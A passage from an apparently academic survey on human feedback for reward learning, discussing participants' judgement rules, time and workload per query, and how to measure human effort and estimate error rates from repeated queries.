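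These answers would be errors by a simulated teacher's standard, although a robot owner might well agree with the volunteers. The volunteers' answers may also have matched the true reward more often than usual, because the screen showed each clip's total reward to help with difficult pairs.

People can also judge clips by a different rule from the one the reward model assumes. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025) considers two rules in a simulated delivery task with clips of three actions. People may add up the rewards in each clip, or they may judge by regret, which is how far the actions fell short of the best available. Suppose one vehicle starts on an expensive road and makes the best possible moves, while another starts on a cheap road and wastes a move. The first has less regret, even though the second may earn more.

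The study's experiments train people or change the question to bring their answers closer to a chosen rule. This could make answers more consistent without changing the algorithm. However, the query count doesn't include the time spent on training, and the training may teach people to express the rule instead of what they want.

### Time and effort

Recent human trials often ask little of each participant. *CRED* (2026) asked each person six queries per task and compared only three conditions to avoid tiring them. *PAWS* (2026) collected 500 comparisons for each of two tasks from ten people, so each person gave only 50 per task. Pooling answers makes sense when everyone wants the same thing, such as an open door, but if people want different things, the pooled answers will contain contradictions even when nobody has made a mistake. The participants also could not call a tie, so they had to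 guess whenever two clips looked the same to them.

The number of inputs people give can be a poor guide to how long they take. *Contrastive Learning from Exploratory Actions* (2025) timed people as they chose a robot's behaviour with two interfaces. In one, they answered queries, and in the other, they searched possible behaviours and tried out those that looked promising.

| | Query interface | Search interface |
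|---|---|---|
| Average inputs per person | 15.3 | 72.7 |
| Seconds per input | 27 | 9 |
| Total seconds | 415 | 654 |

The search interface needed almost five times as many inputs but took only about 1.6 times as long. The average of 27 seconds per query is far more than the four seconds used in many estimates of human work.

Time is also an incomplete measure of effort. Merker and colleagues used a standard workload questionnaire, the NASA Task Load Index, to compare 12 people who answered queries with 12 others who corrected a robot by moving its arm. Physical demand averaged 3.8 for queries and 31.7 for moving the arm. Average workload excluding physical demand was 20.1 for queries and 22.7 for moving the arm, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Answering queries was clearly less physically demanding, but there was little evidence that it took less thought.

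In the same study, correcting the robot's starting beliefs improved what it learned from ten queries but did not change the participants' workload. Explaining the queries reduced that workload. A better method can therefore reduce the number of queries, the effort each one takes, or both.

### What to count

Time is the best measure of the human effort a method requires. If one method needs 50 queries at ten seconds each and another needs 80 at five seconds, the first uses fewer queries but takes 500 seconds instead of 400. The total should include time spent on skipped queries, practice and instructions. Researchers should report waiting time separately, because a person can do something else while an agent trains if the gaps are long enough.

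The number of queries is still worth reporting because it allows comparison with simulated results and because time per answer varies with the interface and the person. The total should include skipped queries, with their number also given separately, because a method that gets 60 usable answers from 100 queries has a different problem from one that gets 95.

Correct answers make a poor budget because researchers can count them only when they already know the true reward. Nobody has a true reward for a backflip, and the volunteers in *Residual Reward Models* sometimes had good reason to disagree with the one they were shown. Errors are still important for understanding why a method failed, and researchers can estimate them by repeating some queries later in the session. If a person errs independently with probability e, the chance of getting the same answer twice is

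(1 − e)² + e²

If errors are independent, a person who answers the same comparison twice should give the same answer 68% of the time at an error rate of 20%, and 88% of the time at *ANOLE*'s 6.2%. Repeats can't detect a misunderstanding that leads to the same wrong answer each time, and people may remember their earlier choice. But repeats don't require a true reward, and comparing those from early and late in the session could show whether tiredness makes people less consistent.

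A human trial might report 100 queries with eight skipped, 15 minutes of answering and 40 minutes of waiting, and the same answer both times on 17 of 20 repeated queries. Those repeats would suggest an error rate of about 8% per answer, although the estimate would be rough with only 20 of them.
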